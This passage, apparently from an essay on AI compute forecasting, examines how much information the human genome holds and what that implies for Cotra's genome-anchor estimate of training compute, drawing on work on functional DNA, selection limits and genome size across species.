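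With that many parameters, Cotra's formula would give about 700 times less training compute, and the parameter count would fall below her range. But the estimate relies on one experiment with one simple function. Smith calls this a dramatic extrapolation but points out that the total depends on the logarithm of how rare useful proteins are, which limits the effect of an error. If they were as rare as one in 1e33, the total would only triple. Regulation is a bigger worry, because the factor of two used for it is a guess.

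Smith's estimates are lower still. He models the cell as a network of interacting chemicals, estimates that describing it takes 2.4 million or 32 million bits, depending on what counts as part of the network, and divides by 50 because human and chimpanzee DNA are about 98 percent alike. That leaves 6 or 81 kilobytes for whatever makes humans intelligent and other animals not. Even if the division were sound, the result would measure only the changes needed to turn an ape into a human, and would leave out everything the two share, which a developer starting from scratch would also need.

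Critics of Baum's book attacked the theory more than the numbers. Hoare (2004), in *Yes we think, but not like a machine does*, disputes that the mind is like a computer program, which would leave no reason to treat the genome as source code for one. Metapsychology's review, *What Is Thought?*, questions the link between compression and understanding, noting that WinZip compresses files and nobody thinks it understands them. Baum can partly answer this with the learning bound, which applies to a short rule that has passed many tests and is then applied to new ones, whereas a zip file reproduces one file. But the bound only supports the claim that the rule will do well on similar tests, and Baum would need a further argument to show that the rule understands anything.

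### Kurzweil and Myers

Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design is simpler than people assume. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes his estimate that lossless compression, which removes repetition, shrinks the genome from 800 million bytes to about 50 million. He assigned half of that to the brain and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. He was arguing against the view that a comparable system would need trillions of lines. Putting 25 million parameters into Cotra's formula would lower the genome anchor's estimate about fifteenfold.

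PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, replied that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design. *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, Gizmodo's reprint of his first response, describes the genome's contents as molecular tools and bits of conditional logic that make cells respond to their surroundings, and says the brain emerges from how the cells interact. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to read the design off the genome and was only estimating its complexity. Myers (2010) rejected that too in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip, he wrote, doesn't show how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it. He added that every pyramidal neuron, a common cell type in the cortex, has its own shape and connections, which the genome doesn't specify.

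Myers accepts that the genome is small but denies that its size limits the complexity of the brain. Whether he is right depends on where the additional complexity comes from. If development used only the genome and the machinery that reads it, the two together would completely describe the brain, however intricate it looked. Random variation between neurons would add little to that description, since an instruction to vary them at random is short. But if useful information also comes from outside, the brain can end up containing more information than the genome. In the chip example, programmers supply this information as software.

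The compression argument already allows for this, because it assumes that the brain learns most of what it knows. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* compares DNA to the source code of a machine-learning project, which is usually far smaller than the trained weights it produces. Myers's objection therefore weakens Kurzweil's case more than Cotra's, since Kurzweil wanted to understand and copy the finished brain, while Cotra counts the cost of experience separately. The genome anchor would be weaker if much of the information for building the *learner* came from outside the DNA. A commenter in the discussion *The DNA can give us an upper bound on the information needed* suggests this, arguing that if the genome is only 50 megabytes, the womb could contribute more.

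### Whether designers could run the same search

Evolution and a human designer could both search over 6e9 bits but search different spaces, because what the bits produce depends on how they are decoded. Cells have a particular way of turning a genome into a brain, and at least one genome is known to produce a human this way. Designers would need their own way of turning 750 million numbers into a network as large as a brain, and nobody knows whether the networks it could produce would include a good one.

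Cotra doubts that researchers could find such a scheme quickly. An ordinary network makes few assumptions about how intelligence works, which is part of why people can build one without understanding the brain. Cutting its parameters a millionfold would move it much closer to conventional programming, which requires programmers to know what to write. She also points out that a method with so few parameters would have saved researchers a lot of computation on language, games and images if it had worked as well as ordinary networks. They weren't using one by 2020, which suggests that it is hard to find. Even with a good scheme, gradient descent might work badly or not at all, and the data requirement could then rise much faster with the number of parameters than it does for ordinary networks.

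In his 2008 post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the hope of building an AI without understanding intelligence, and listed evolving one with a huge amount of computing power as an example. A small genome doesn't answer his objection, because it shows that a compact solution exists, not that a blind search can find it. Large language models have since weakened his general point, because their developers trained them without knowing in detail how they would work. But those developers used ordinary networks, not compact codes for building networks.

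Baum accepts nearly all of the compression argument but rejects the idea that designers could simply rerun evolution. In 2004 he concluded that AI would be significantly harder to build than most authors thought, because evolution had already done most of the computation behind the mind. In 2008 he called direct simulation of evolution hopeless, citing Smith's figure of around 1e44 creatures. But nearly all of those creatures must have been microbes without neurons, so the figure is little help in estimating how much search evolution needed to produce brains.

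Baum thought writing the program by hand was equally hopeless. Finding the most compact program that fits a set of examples is typically NP-hard, which means the running time of every known method grows impractically fast in the worst case. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because training a neural network to fit its examples is also NP-hard in the worst case, and gradient descent usually manages it anyway. Baum proposed that people divide the problem into small parts and let automated searches write the code for each, so that no single search had to cover anything like a whole genome.

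## How much information the human genome holds

Cotra based her figure of 750 million parameters on the length of the DNA sequence. Kurzweil, Baum and Smith estimated far less useful content, largely because they were counting different things. "The information in the genome" can mean the sequence's storage capacity, its size after compression, the content that natural selection maintains, or the part of that content that helps build a brain.

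### Storage capacity

Cotra puts the genome's capacity at 750 million bytes, but a more exact count of 3.1 billion base pairs raises it to 775 million. Both figures are for one set of chromosomes, and most human cells carry two, one from each parent. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) gives a count of 6.4 billion base pairs for the two sets together, or 1.6 billion bytes.

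The second set of chromosomes adds little information because any two human genomes are nearly identical. *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (2020) describes a program, DNAZip, that stores one person's genome as a list of differences from a standard human sequence. Many of those differences are already in a public catalogue of single-letter variants, so the program stores only a yes or no for each catalogue entry. The file for one person took 4.2 million bytes, and better coding of the yes-or-no entries reduced it to 3.9 million. The file can't be decoded without the standard sequence and the catalogue, so its size measures only how much one person differs from others. Almost any human genome can produce a human learner, so it makes sense for the genome anchor to count one set of chromosomes.

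### Compressed size

A compressor saves space by predicting what comes next. Recording a base takes one bit if the compressor gave it a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave all four bases equal probability. Language models are trained to minimise the same quantity, the average number of bits per symbol. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) therefore treats language modelling and lossless compression as equivalent, with the caveat that a strict count includes the bits needed to store the model's parameters.

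DNA is hard to predict, so even specialised compressors need roughly 1.6 bits per base for a human chromosome. At that rate, the whole genome would take up about 620 million bytes. Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is far below anything lossless compression achieves.

The caveat about parameters matters a great deal for genomic language models. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs from all kinds of organisms. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 80 billion bytes, about a hundred times as much as the uncompressed human genome, so it would be impractical for compressing a single genome. But its training dataset has 8.8 trillion bases, or 2.2 trillion bytes, and the parameters would add less than 4 percent to that.

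Lossless compression also has to keep details that make no difference to the organism. *Empirical Lossless Compression Bound of a Data Sequence* (2023) reports tests on a protein-coding sequence of 2,907 bases, which can hold up to 5,814 bits. Most of the models saved almost nothing. A model that read the bases in the correct groups of three, as cells do, needed 5,278 bits. Encoding only the protein's chain of amino acids took 4,048 bits. The other 1,230 bits distinguish between DNA sequences that produce the same protein.

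The problem is worse for DNA that has no function, because a random string of letters can't be compressed and takes the full two bits per base even if the organism could do without it. Evolution had to find only the functional part of the genome, and biologists have estimated its size from biochemical activity, conservation across species and the harm that mutations do.

### Biochemical activity

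ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, was a large project to map activity across the human genome. Its researchers recorded where cells copy DNA into RNA, where the proteins that switch genes on and off attach, and how cells package the DNA. In 2012 they reported that about 80 percent of the genome was functional, counting any stretch that showed at least one of these kinds of activity.

In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) object that this total depends on which experiments the project ran and which statistical cutoffs it used. They also doubt that copying into RNA is enough to show function. For example, cells copy introns along with the rest of a gene and then cut them out. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues add that half to two-thirds of the genome consists of disabled transposable elements, sequences that once copied themselves from place to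 place. This is hard to reconcile with 80 percent of the genome being useful.

ENCODE's data can also support a much lower figure. According to Rands and colleagues, protein-coding sequences and the specific sites where proteins bind to DNA cover only about 9 percent of the genome.

The genome anchor needs a narrower definition of function than biochemical activity. In an abstract in *Human genome meeting 2016* (2016), the biologist Dan Graur divides functional DNA into "literal" DNA, where selection acts on the order of the letters, and "indifferent" DNA, where only the DNA's presence matters. A spacer that separates two genes may be essential, but if any sequence of letters would work, it contains almost no information.

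### Conservation across species

Mutations occur throughout the genome, and selection tends to remove the harmful ones. If a stretch of DNA has changed much less than expected since two species separated, it is probably functional in both.

Rands and colleagues studied insertions and deletions, mutations that add or remove letters of DNA. Where DNA has no function, these mutations fall more or less at random, so long stretches without any are rare, and a simple formula predicts how rare. When the researchers lined up the genomes of two mammals, they found far more of these long stretches than the formula predicted. They added up the excess, subtracting from each stretch the length that would have been free of insertions and deletions by chance.

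The amount of constrained sequence depended on which species they compared. Humans and mice share about 69 million base pairs of it, humans and dogs about 101 million, and humans and horses about 111 million. More distant relatives share less because species gain and lose functional DNA outside protein-coding genes as they evolve. The researchers estimated that half of this DNA turns over in about 130 million years, compared with more than a billion years for protein-coding sequence. They extrapolated to zero evolutionary distance to estimate how much of the human genome is functional now, and got 253 million base pairs, or 8.2 percent of the genome, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 percent. The extrapolation assumes that the amount of functional DNA stays constant and that each type turns over at a steady rate. The range doesn't account for errors in those assumptions.

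Other researchers count single-letter changes across many species at once. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* compares humans with 33 other mammals, some as distant as the platypus, and finds constraint in 215 million base pairs, about 7 percent of the genome. The Zoonomia project's 2023 papers, based on about 240 mammals, put the figure at about 11 percent. Adding species makes weak constraint easier to detect, because each lineage can provide more evidence of where selection has removed mutations.

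Broad comparisons miss functional DNA specific to one branch of the mammals. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports regulatory elements (DNA that helps control genes) that are constrained only in primates. Data from 141,456 people showed that selection still acts against mutations in these elements. Counting them would raise an estimate based only on DNA shared by most mammals. Across methods and species, comparative estimates range from 3 to 15 percent of the genome.

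### Mutational load

Mutational load is the loss of fitness that a population suffers because harmful mutations keep arising. *The Case for Junk DNA* uses it to set an upper limit on how much of the genome is functional. Each person has about 70 to 150 new mutations. If a population could withstand only one harmful mutation per person per generation, at most about 1 percent of the genome could be functional. More recent models allow for several slightly harmful mutations at a time, and estimates of 2.1 to 10 per generation raise the limit to about 10 percent.

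Graur's 2017 version of the argument uses family size to limit how much of the genome can be functional. If the genome has n functional sites and each suffers a harmful mutation with probability u per generation, then in a standard model a person with no harmful mutations has e^(2nu) times the average fitness. Graur interpreted this ratio as the number of children each adult must have to keep the population stable, and used historical data to cap it at 1.8, or 3.6 per couple. That limits 2nu to about 0.6. If the genome has 3.2 billion sites in total and u is 5e-9, at most about 2 percent of the genome can be functional.

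Galeota-Sprung and colleagues reject the comparison with a mutation-free person because no such person will ever exist. If 5 percent of the genome were functional and each mutation reduced fitness by 1 percent in someone with two copies, the probability that a person had no mutations would be about e^(−320). They instead calculate the fitness of the best individual likely to appear in a population of a billion, which is e^(5√(nus)) times the average, where s is the harm done by each mutation. Under the same assumptions, this individual would have 1.56 times average fitness, compared with 4.95 times for a mutation-free person.

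Even if every base were functional, the fittest individual would need to be only 1.9 times as fit as the average if each mutation reduced fitness by 0.1 percent, compared with 7.4 times if each reduced it by 1 percent. Mutational load therefore can't set a firm limit on the functional share of the genome without good data on how harmful typical mutations are. Graur's limit of 2 percent is also hard to reconcile with the constrained sequence that humans and mice alone share, which amounts to 2.2 percent of the human genome.

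### Why a conserved base carries less than two bits

The 253 million constrained base pairs could hold 63 million bytes, but that figure assumes selection has fixed every letter. In protein-coding DNA, each group of three letters has 64 possible combinations, which specify only 20 amino acids or a stop signal. A commenter on *Surely the cumulative power of natural selection is beyond human intelligence?* points out that each group can specify at most about 4.4 bits of protein sequence instead of 6. Evo 2 learned this pattern from raw DNA. Brixi and colleagues found that its predictions changed less when they altered the third letter of a group, a change that often has no effect on the protein.

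The sequence of regulatory DNA is often flexible too. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. Rands and colleagues cite human heart enhancers whose sequences are only weakly conserved in mice. Most of them still switch genes on in the expected tissue when researchers put them into mouse embryos.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give an exact measure of how much selection has specified. They compare the probability of each possible sequence under selection, ψ(g), with its probability if evolution had run without selection, φ(g):

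information in bits = Σ ψ(g) × log2(ψ(g)/φ(g))

The sum runs over all possible sequences g. If all four letters are equally likely at a position without selection, the position holds two bits when selection always produces an A. It holds one bit when selection produces only A and G, equally often, and about 0.64 bits when A appears 70 percent of the time and each of the other letters 10 percent. The genome holds more information the more reliably evolution would produce the same letters again under the same conditions.

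Information can also build up outside the regions where biologists detect selection. In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues modelled a trait influenced by 1,000 positions, each with two possible variants and under very weak selection. Each position held only 0.088 bits, but together the positions specified the trait with 88 bits. The 63 million bytes are therefore an upper limit for the constrained regions but not for the whole genome, because traits that depend on thousands of genes with small effects could add to the total.

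### How fast selection can store information

Natural selection can only store information if some individuals leave more offspring than others. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post by Yudkowsky, gives a simple version of the resulting limit. If a couple has 16 children and only two reproduce, selection has halved the group three times, which is three bits. Mammals usually have fewer offspring and many deaths are due to chance, so he put their rate at about one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection.

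The idea goes back to Kimura's 1961 paper, *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*. Kimura measured genetic information by how improbable it would be by chance, and showed that it accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces an older one. He put that loss at 0.199 per generation, equivalent to about 0.29 bits. He estimated that animals had gained around 1e8 bits, or 12.5 million bytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. That excludes the information their ancestors already had, such as the information for most of the machinery of the cell.

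In 1995 Robert Worden derived a similar limit on how fast the information expressed in any one part of an organism can grow, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. David MacKay disagreed, and *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits him with showing that selection gains information faster with recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction. In MacKay's model, a population gains about one bit per generation without recombination and can gain on the order of √G bits with it, where G is the size of the genome. For 5e8 bits of functional genome, that is about 20,000 bits per generation.

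Worden replied that the model assumes each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness, whatever the other genes are. Real genes interact, and a variant that helps in one combination may do harm in another, so he thought his own limit still applied.

Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit that holds for interacting genes:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies in the population. With an N of 10,000, a k of 2 and a modest C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, a population could gain 6e8 bits, or 75 million bytes. Hledík and colleagues think a gain this large is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

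Strong selection stores information inefficiently. A new variant in a population of N individuals has a 1 in N chance of spreading to the whole population by luck. To guarantee that it spreads, selection must stop everyone without it from reproducing, and the population gains only one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection slightly improves the variant's odds and leaves the outcome mostly to chance, and the population can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. Kimura and Worden left out chance, which is why their limits were so much lower.

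Selection also has to preserve information against new mutations. Earlier work suggested that it could maintain only about 1/μ functional sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site. At a rate of 1e-8, that is 1e8 sites, or 25 million bytes at two bits each. Yudkowsky proposed the same limit for the human genome. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, computer simulations contradicted his calculation, although that doesn't prove that the genome contains more.

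Hledík and colleagues explain that, with recombination and weak selection, a population can maintain about N/μ bits per unit of cost, where N is the population size and μ is the mutation rate. For a population of 10,000 with a cost of 0.03, this gives 3e10 bits, five times the storage capacity of the genome. The limit on how much information selection can maintain is therefore no reason to reduce the estimate of 63 million bytes. The limit on how fast selection can add information is a reason to reduce it only if selection was mostly strong.

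### The brain's share

Roughly four-fifths of human protein-coding genes are active in the brain, but only about one in eight is much more active there than in other tissues. A developer using ordinary computers has no reason to reproduce some of the genes in the larger group, such as those every cell needs to process energy or repair its DNA. The smaller group excludes genes that are essential for wiring the brain but also function elsewhere in the body.

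Counting genes also misses most of the functional genome. Only about 33 million of the constrained base pairs code for protein. Much of the rest controls when and where genes are active. About a quarter of all the constrained sequence falls into none of the categories Rands and colleagues examined, and no one can sort it neatly by organ.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees excludes the housekeeping genes that both species share. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. If they were spread evenly, about 1.4 million would fall in the functional 8.2 percent of the genome, and at two bits each they would take about 360,000 bytes. This count still includes changes in immunity, skin and digestion, and many that had no effect, but it leaves out longer insertions and duplications.

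The limits on selection still leave a wide range of estimates. Humans and chimpanzees separated at least six million years ago, or about 250,000 human generations. Since then, selection could have stored about 30,000 bytes at one bit per generation, or almost 19 million bytes at 600 bits per generation. Like Smith's estimate, both figures leave out the ape brain that those changes modified.

Hledík and colleagues' measure clearly defines the brain's information as the difference, in bits, between the brains that selection produces and those that would arise without it. They prove that this difference can't exceed the information selection has put into the genome. But in practice no one can calculate it for a brain, and it wouldn't divide the genome into separate shares for each organ, because the same stretch of DNA can contribute to both the brain and the heart.

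### Effect on the genome anchor

The functional genome is a better basis for the compression argument than the full sequence. In the learning bound, two genomes that differ only in letters that have no effect count as the same hypothesis, so a search doesn't need extra examples to choose between them. Using the 253 million functional base pairs instead of the whole genome reduces Cotra's median from 3e33 to about 4e32 FLOP, well within the uncertainty she already allowed for. This uses her exponent of 0.8, with which ten times fewer parameters require about 6.3 times less training compute. With an exponent of 1, the median would fall to about 2.5e32 FLOP.

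The table uses Cotra's assumption of one parameter per byte and scales her median of 3e33 FLOP. The two brain-related rows are illustrations, since neither is a measured share of the genome. Only the human–chimpanzee figure is below her range of parameter counts, which starts at about 750,000.

| What is counted | Bytes, or parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity, both sets of chromosomes | 1.6e9 | 5.5e33 |
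| Storage capacity, one set | 7.8e8 | 3.1e33 |
| Compressed size at 1.6 bits per base | 6.2e8 | 2.6e33 |
| ENCODE's 80 percent, at two bits per base | 6.2e8 | 2.6e33 |
| Zoonomia's 11 percent, at two bits per base | 8.5e7 | 5.3e32 |
| 8.2 percent from Rands and colleagues, at two bits per base | 6.3e7 | 4.1e32 |
| The same 8.2 percent, at 1.4 bits per base, as in the amino-acid example | 4.4e7 | 3.1e32 |
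| Graur's limit of about 2 percent, at two bits per base | 1.6e7 | 1.3e32 |
| Gain since the Cambrian, from Kimura | 1.3e7 | 1.1e32 |
| One-eighth of the 8.2 percent, by analogy with genes most active in the brain | 7.9e6 | 7.9e31 |
| Single-letter changes in functional DNA since the split from chimpanzees | 3.6e5 | 6.6e30 |

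## Genome size across species and what it says about cognition

In 1951 Alfred Mirsky and Hans Ris published the first major survey of animal genome sizes. Their measurements contradicted early molecular biologists' expectation that complex animals would have more DNA than simple ones. *Junk DNA and the Onion Test*, a Science 2.0 column by the biologist T. Ryan Gregory, quotes their comparison of the chicken with the amphiuma, an eel-like salamander that has 70 times as much DNA in each cell.

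A species' C-value is the amount of DNA in one of its egg or sperm cells. According to *Selfish genetic elements*, C. A. Thomas coined the term "C-value paradox" in 1971 for the lack of a clear relationship between C-value and an organism's complexity. Most researchers now call it the C-value enigma. The discovery of non-coding DNA, which doesn't specify proteins, explained how similar species could have such different amounts of DNA, but not why they do.

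The table gives some genome sizes in base pairs and in bytes, at two bits per base pair.

| Species | Base pairs | Bytes | Size relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 0.1 billion | 25 million | 0.03 |
| Pufferfish | 0.4 billion | 100 million | 0.13 |
| Chicken | 1.1 billion | 275 million | 0.35 |
| Mouse | 2.7 billion | 675 million | 0.9 |
| Human | 3.1 billion | 775 million | 1 |
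| Onion | 16 billion | 4 billion | 5 |
| Axolotl (a salamander) | 32 billion | 8 billion | 10 |
| South American lungfish | 91 billion | 23 billion | 30 |
| Neuse River waterdog (a salamander) | 117 billion | 29 billion | 38 |
| *Tmesipteris oblanceolata* (a fern) | 160 billion | 40 billion | 52 |

The fern has the largest genome yet found. Fernández, Amice and colleagues measured it by staining the DNA and comparing its brightness with that of plants of known genome size (*A 160 Gbp fork fern genome shatters size record for eukaryotes*, 2024). They also list the waterdog, and a marbled lungfish with 130 billion base pairs. The South American lungfish has the largest animal genome sequenced so far, according to *The genomes of all lungfish inform on genome expansion and tetrapod evolution* (Schartl, Woltering and colleagues, 2024). The pufferfish and onion figures come from *The Case for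 Junk DNA*. The chicken figure combines Mirsky and Ris's ratio with Gregory's estimate that the amphiuma has about 25 times as much DNA as a human.

If Cotra had based her parameter count on the onion genome instead of the human genome, her formula would have produced a training compute estimate nearly four times as large.

### Why some genomes are so large

Most of the extra DNA in giant animal genomes comes from self-copying transposable elements. They make up about 85 billion of the South American lungfish's 91 billion base pairs. Schartl and colleagues estimate that over the past 100 million years, its genome grew by more than the length of a human genome every 10 million years. Animals normally silence transposable elements with small RNA molecules, but in this lungfish most of those molecules seem to be degraded. Salamanders instead delete transposable elements several times more slowly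 than humans or zebrafish do, according to estimates reported in Scientific American's *Junk DNA Deforms Salamander Bodies*.

A new copy of a sequence adds almost nothing to a genome's description length, because "repeat this sequence here" is a short instruction. Over millions of years, each copy accumulates its own random mutations and becomes harder to compress, though it still does nothing for the organism.

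Genomes also grow when an organism duplicates all its chromosomes. Fernández and colleagues believe that each cell of the record fern has eight sets of chromosomes, compared with two in a human cell. An egg cell would then have four sets of about 40 billion base pairs each. One set would still be 13 times as long as the human genome, so duplication can't fully explain the fern's genome size. Fernández and colleagues attribute the rest to repetitive DNA.

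Selection often fails to remove excess DNA. As a rough rule, it can't act on a mutation that changes fitness by less than one divided by the effective population size, which measures how strongly chance affects which variants spread. *The Case for Junk DNA* gives a historical effective population size of about 10,000 for humans, so an insertion that reduced fitness by less than 0.01 percent could spread almost as easily as a harmless one. But weak selection may not explain which genomes become enormous. *Genomic Gigantism is not Associated with Reduced Selection Efficiency in Neotropical Salamanders* (Rios-Carlos, Segovia-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) found no link between genome size and weaker selection in the salamanders it studied.

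How an animal lives also affects how much DNA it can tolerate. Frog genomes reach 13 billion base pairs, but the ornate burrowing frog of the Australian desert has only 1.06 billion. Its tadpoles must grow legs within a few days, before their puddles dry up, and cells with less DNA can develop faster.

### The onion test

Under Gregory's onion test, anyone who claims that most non-coding DNA has a function should be able to explain why an onion needs about five times as much DNA for that function as a human does. Gregory was responding to people who took a few useful stretches of non-coding DNA as evidence that nearly all of it is useful. Some thought a designer wouldn't have included useless DNA, and others thought natural selection would have removed it.

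Similar plants within the onion genus also differ widely in genome size. One close relative of the onion has less than half as much DNA, and another has nearly twice as much. *The Case for Junk DNA* notes that this variation doesn't come from extra sets of chromosomes.

The test doesn't prove that most human DNA is useless, because someone could accept that onions have a lot of junk DNA and still claim that humans use all of theirs. They would then need a reason to treat humans differently, and the evidence that selection maintains only around a tenth of the human genome counts against that claim.

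### Counting genes and regulatory DNA

The number of genes also fails as a measure of complexity, although it looked better than genome size once biologists knew how much DNA was non-coding. *The calculation of information and organismal complexity* lists 19,500 genes for the roundworm, about 25,000 for humans and at least 46,000 for rice, and calls this mismatch the G-value paradox. The human figure has since fallen to about 20,000, even closer to the worm's, although a human has nearly 300 million times as many neurons. Schartl and colleagues found 19,777 protein-coding genes in the South American lungfish, so its extra DNA doesn't include extra genes.

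Ryan Taft and John Mattick proposed using the proportion of the genome that is non-coding as a measure of complexity. *A tongue for all seasons*, a paper about newts, explains that they found this proportion increases with complexity. But it also increases whenever transposable elements multiply. About 1.5 percent of human DNA codes for proteins. If the lungfish has a similar amount of coding DNA, that DNA makes up about 0.05 percent of its genome, so the lungfish would rank above humans. Sandwalk (2009), a biochemistry blog, criticised Mattick for attacking the idea of junk DNA without addressing the evidence that had led biologists to accept it.

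A more plausible measure is the amount of regulatory DNA. The same gene can help build several kinds of cell if different regulatory sequences switch it on in each. *Genic regions of a large salamander genome contain long introns* cites non-coding regions that have stayed similar across species as evidence of this regulatory role. It also mentions studies in which the amount of non-coding DNA increased with developmental complexity, though the largest genomes clearly break that pattern. Regulatory DNA is hard to compare across species because estimates of its amount depend on which related species researchers include.

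### Salamanders have more DNA and simpler brains

Amphibians with more DNA tend to have simpler brains. In *Genome size, secondary simplification, and the evolution of the brain in salamanders*, Roth, Nishikawa and Wake describe salamander brains with small numbers of large, poorly differentiated neurons. They compared related groups and concluded that salamanders descended from ancestors with more complex brains.

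They proposed that larger genomes had caused the change. Cells with more DNA are larger, and they divide, migrate and specialise more slowly, so adult salamanders keep some features of embryos. *Cell size predicts morphological complexity in the brains of frogs and salamanders* (Roth, Blanke and Wake, 1994) had already linked larger cells to simpler visual centres. The hypothesis also predicts that the parts of the brain that form late should be affected most. *The Influence of Genome and Cell Size on Brain Morphology in Amphibians* (Roth and Walkowiak, 2015) reports that the late-forming cerebellum is more affected than the main visual centre, as predicted.

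According to Scientific American, salamanders have at most 75,000 fibres in the optic nerve, compared with up to 470,000 in frogs. The bolitoglossine salamanders, whose genomes reach 83 billion base pairs, have lost 50 to 90 percent of their visual neurons and can't tell a crawling insect from a rolling metal pellet. They survive by sitting still and catching prey with extremely fast tongues. Roth and his coauthors report that these salamanders also have well-developed connections from each eye to the same side of the brain, which seem to improve their depth perception.

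Comparisons between species can't establish that the DNA itself caused any of this. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus*, tested the effect of extra DNA directly. They chilled frog eggs shortly after fertilisation, which made the embryos keep an extra set of the mother's chromosomes and gave them 1.5 times the usual DNA. The tadpoles' neurons were about 1.5 times as large, and their brains had about two-thirds as many cells. The brains were only slightly larger than normal and had the usual shape. These tadpoles swam faster than their siblings when startled but cruised more slowly.

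The extra chromosomes were copies of DNA the tadpoles already had, so they added almost no information, yet they still changed how the brain was built. The experiment supports the link between DNA and cell size more than the claim about simplification, since the brain kept its normal structure. Neither group changed its swimming speed over seven rounds of stimulation, so the experiment could not compare how well they learned. Older studies, however, found that salamanders with extra chromosome sets performed worse in water mazes.

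### Birds have less DNA and densely packed neurons

Bird genomes range from 0.89 to 2.11 billion base pairs, all smaller than the human genome. Scientific American attributes this to fast metabolism and the energy demands of flight. Crows and parrots can match great apes on some cognitive tasks with brains the size of a walnut. To find out how, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) examined the brains of 28 bird species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*. They found that parrot and songbird brains have, on average, twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass.

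Many of these neurons are in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex and some neighbouring regions. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) reports 227 million to 3.14 billion pallial neurons in parrots and 136 million to 2.17 billion in songbirds.

A small genome may help cognition by keeping neurons small. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel attributes primate intelligence partly to small neurons, and Scientific American infers that a larger human genome might leave people with fewer brain cells. But a small genome isn't enough. Pigeons and ravens both have small genomes, like other birds, yet *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (2017) reports that ravens have 17 times as many pallial neurons as pigeons.

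### Mice, humans and the upper limit

The number of bytes in a genome can't measure an animal's cognitive capacity. A mouse genome has about 87 percent as many bytes as a human genome, and a lungfish genome has 30 times as many as a human genome. Extra parameters usually help a neural network if it has enough training data, whereas extra DNA seems to have made salamander brains simpler.

A defender of the genome anchor can reply that Cotra used the genome's size only as an upper limit on what evolution had to find, never to rank animals, and that the same limit can apply to a mouse and a human. Her formula includes the brain's computation separately. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 1/1,200 as many as a human. If computation is proportional to the number of neurons, the formula gives a mouse-like model about 1,400 times less training compute for the same horizon, and nearly all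 of that difference comes from the brain's computation. On this view, mice and humans have similar instructions for building a learner, and scale accounts for much of the difference in what they can learn.

Making a brain larger might take little genetic information. If every neural precursor cell divided once more before becoming a neuron, the number of neurons would double, and ten extra rounds of division would multiply it by about a thousand. There is also some evidence that the number of neurons affects cognition. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey of birds in which species with more pallial neurons showed more innovative behaviour. Ravens, which have far more of these neurons than pigeons, performed about as well as great apes in the tests described in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

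Mice and humans have similar byte counts, but this is poor evidence that their instructions are similar, just as two books of the same length can have completely different contents. Rands and colleagues' estimates imply that about 184 million base pairs of functional human DNA aren't detectably conserved in mice. Those base pairs could hold up to 46 million bytes. Regulatory sequences can often change without changing what they do, so this figure overstates the functional difference, but the difference could still include much more than an instruction to grow a bigger brain.

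The history of brain size gives the reply mixed support. *Reptiles Are the Real Bird Brains* (Fessl) describes research finding that neuron numbers rose sharply only four times in more than 300 million years of evolution among reptiles, birds and mammals. If more neurons were easy to produce and always useful, such increases should have been common. They may have been rare because they required other, less likely changes to the brain, or because neurons use a lot of energy and most animals gained too little from having more of them.

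The relative sizes of brain regions also changed as brains evolved. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports 1.6 pallial neurons per cerebellar neuron in parrots, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. Parrots also have an enlarged pathway connecting the two regions. A few changes in growth rates might produce these differences without much new information, but nobody has counted how many it took.

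The reply's claim about an upper limit is stronger, and comparisons between species can lower that limit. The largest bird genomes have about 530 million bytes, so the abilities that ravens share with apes need no more than about 70 percent of the human total. A pufferfish grows a working vertebrate brain from a genome of about 100 million bytes. With about 100 million parameters, Cotra's median would fall from 3e33 to about 6e32 FLOP. But pufferfish can't do human jobs, and we can't tell from their genome how much evolution had to add to produce an animal that can.

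## What development and experience add to the genome

The size of a genome limits the information needed to specify a brain only if nothing else contributes much. DNA can't produce a brain without an egg cell to read it and, in mammals, a womb for the embryo to grow in. Physical processes that no gene specifies then shape the tissue, partly at random, and after birth the senses and other people supply more information. Any of these could add information that the genome anchor leaves out.

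### The egg cell and the womb

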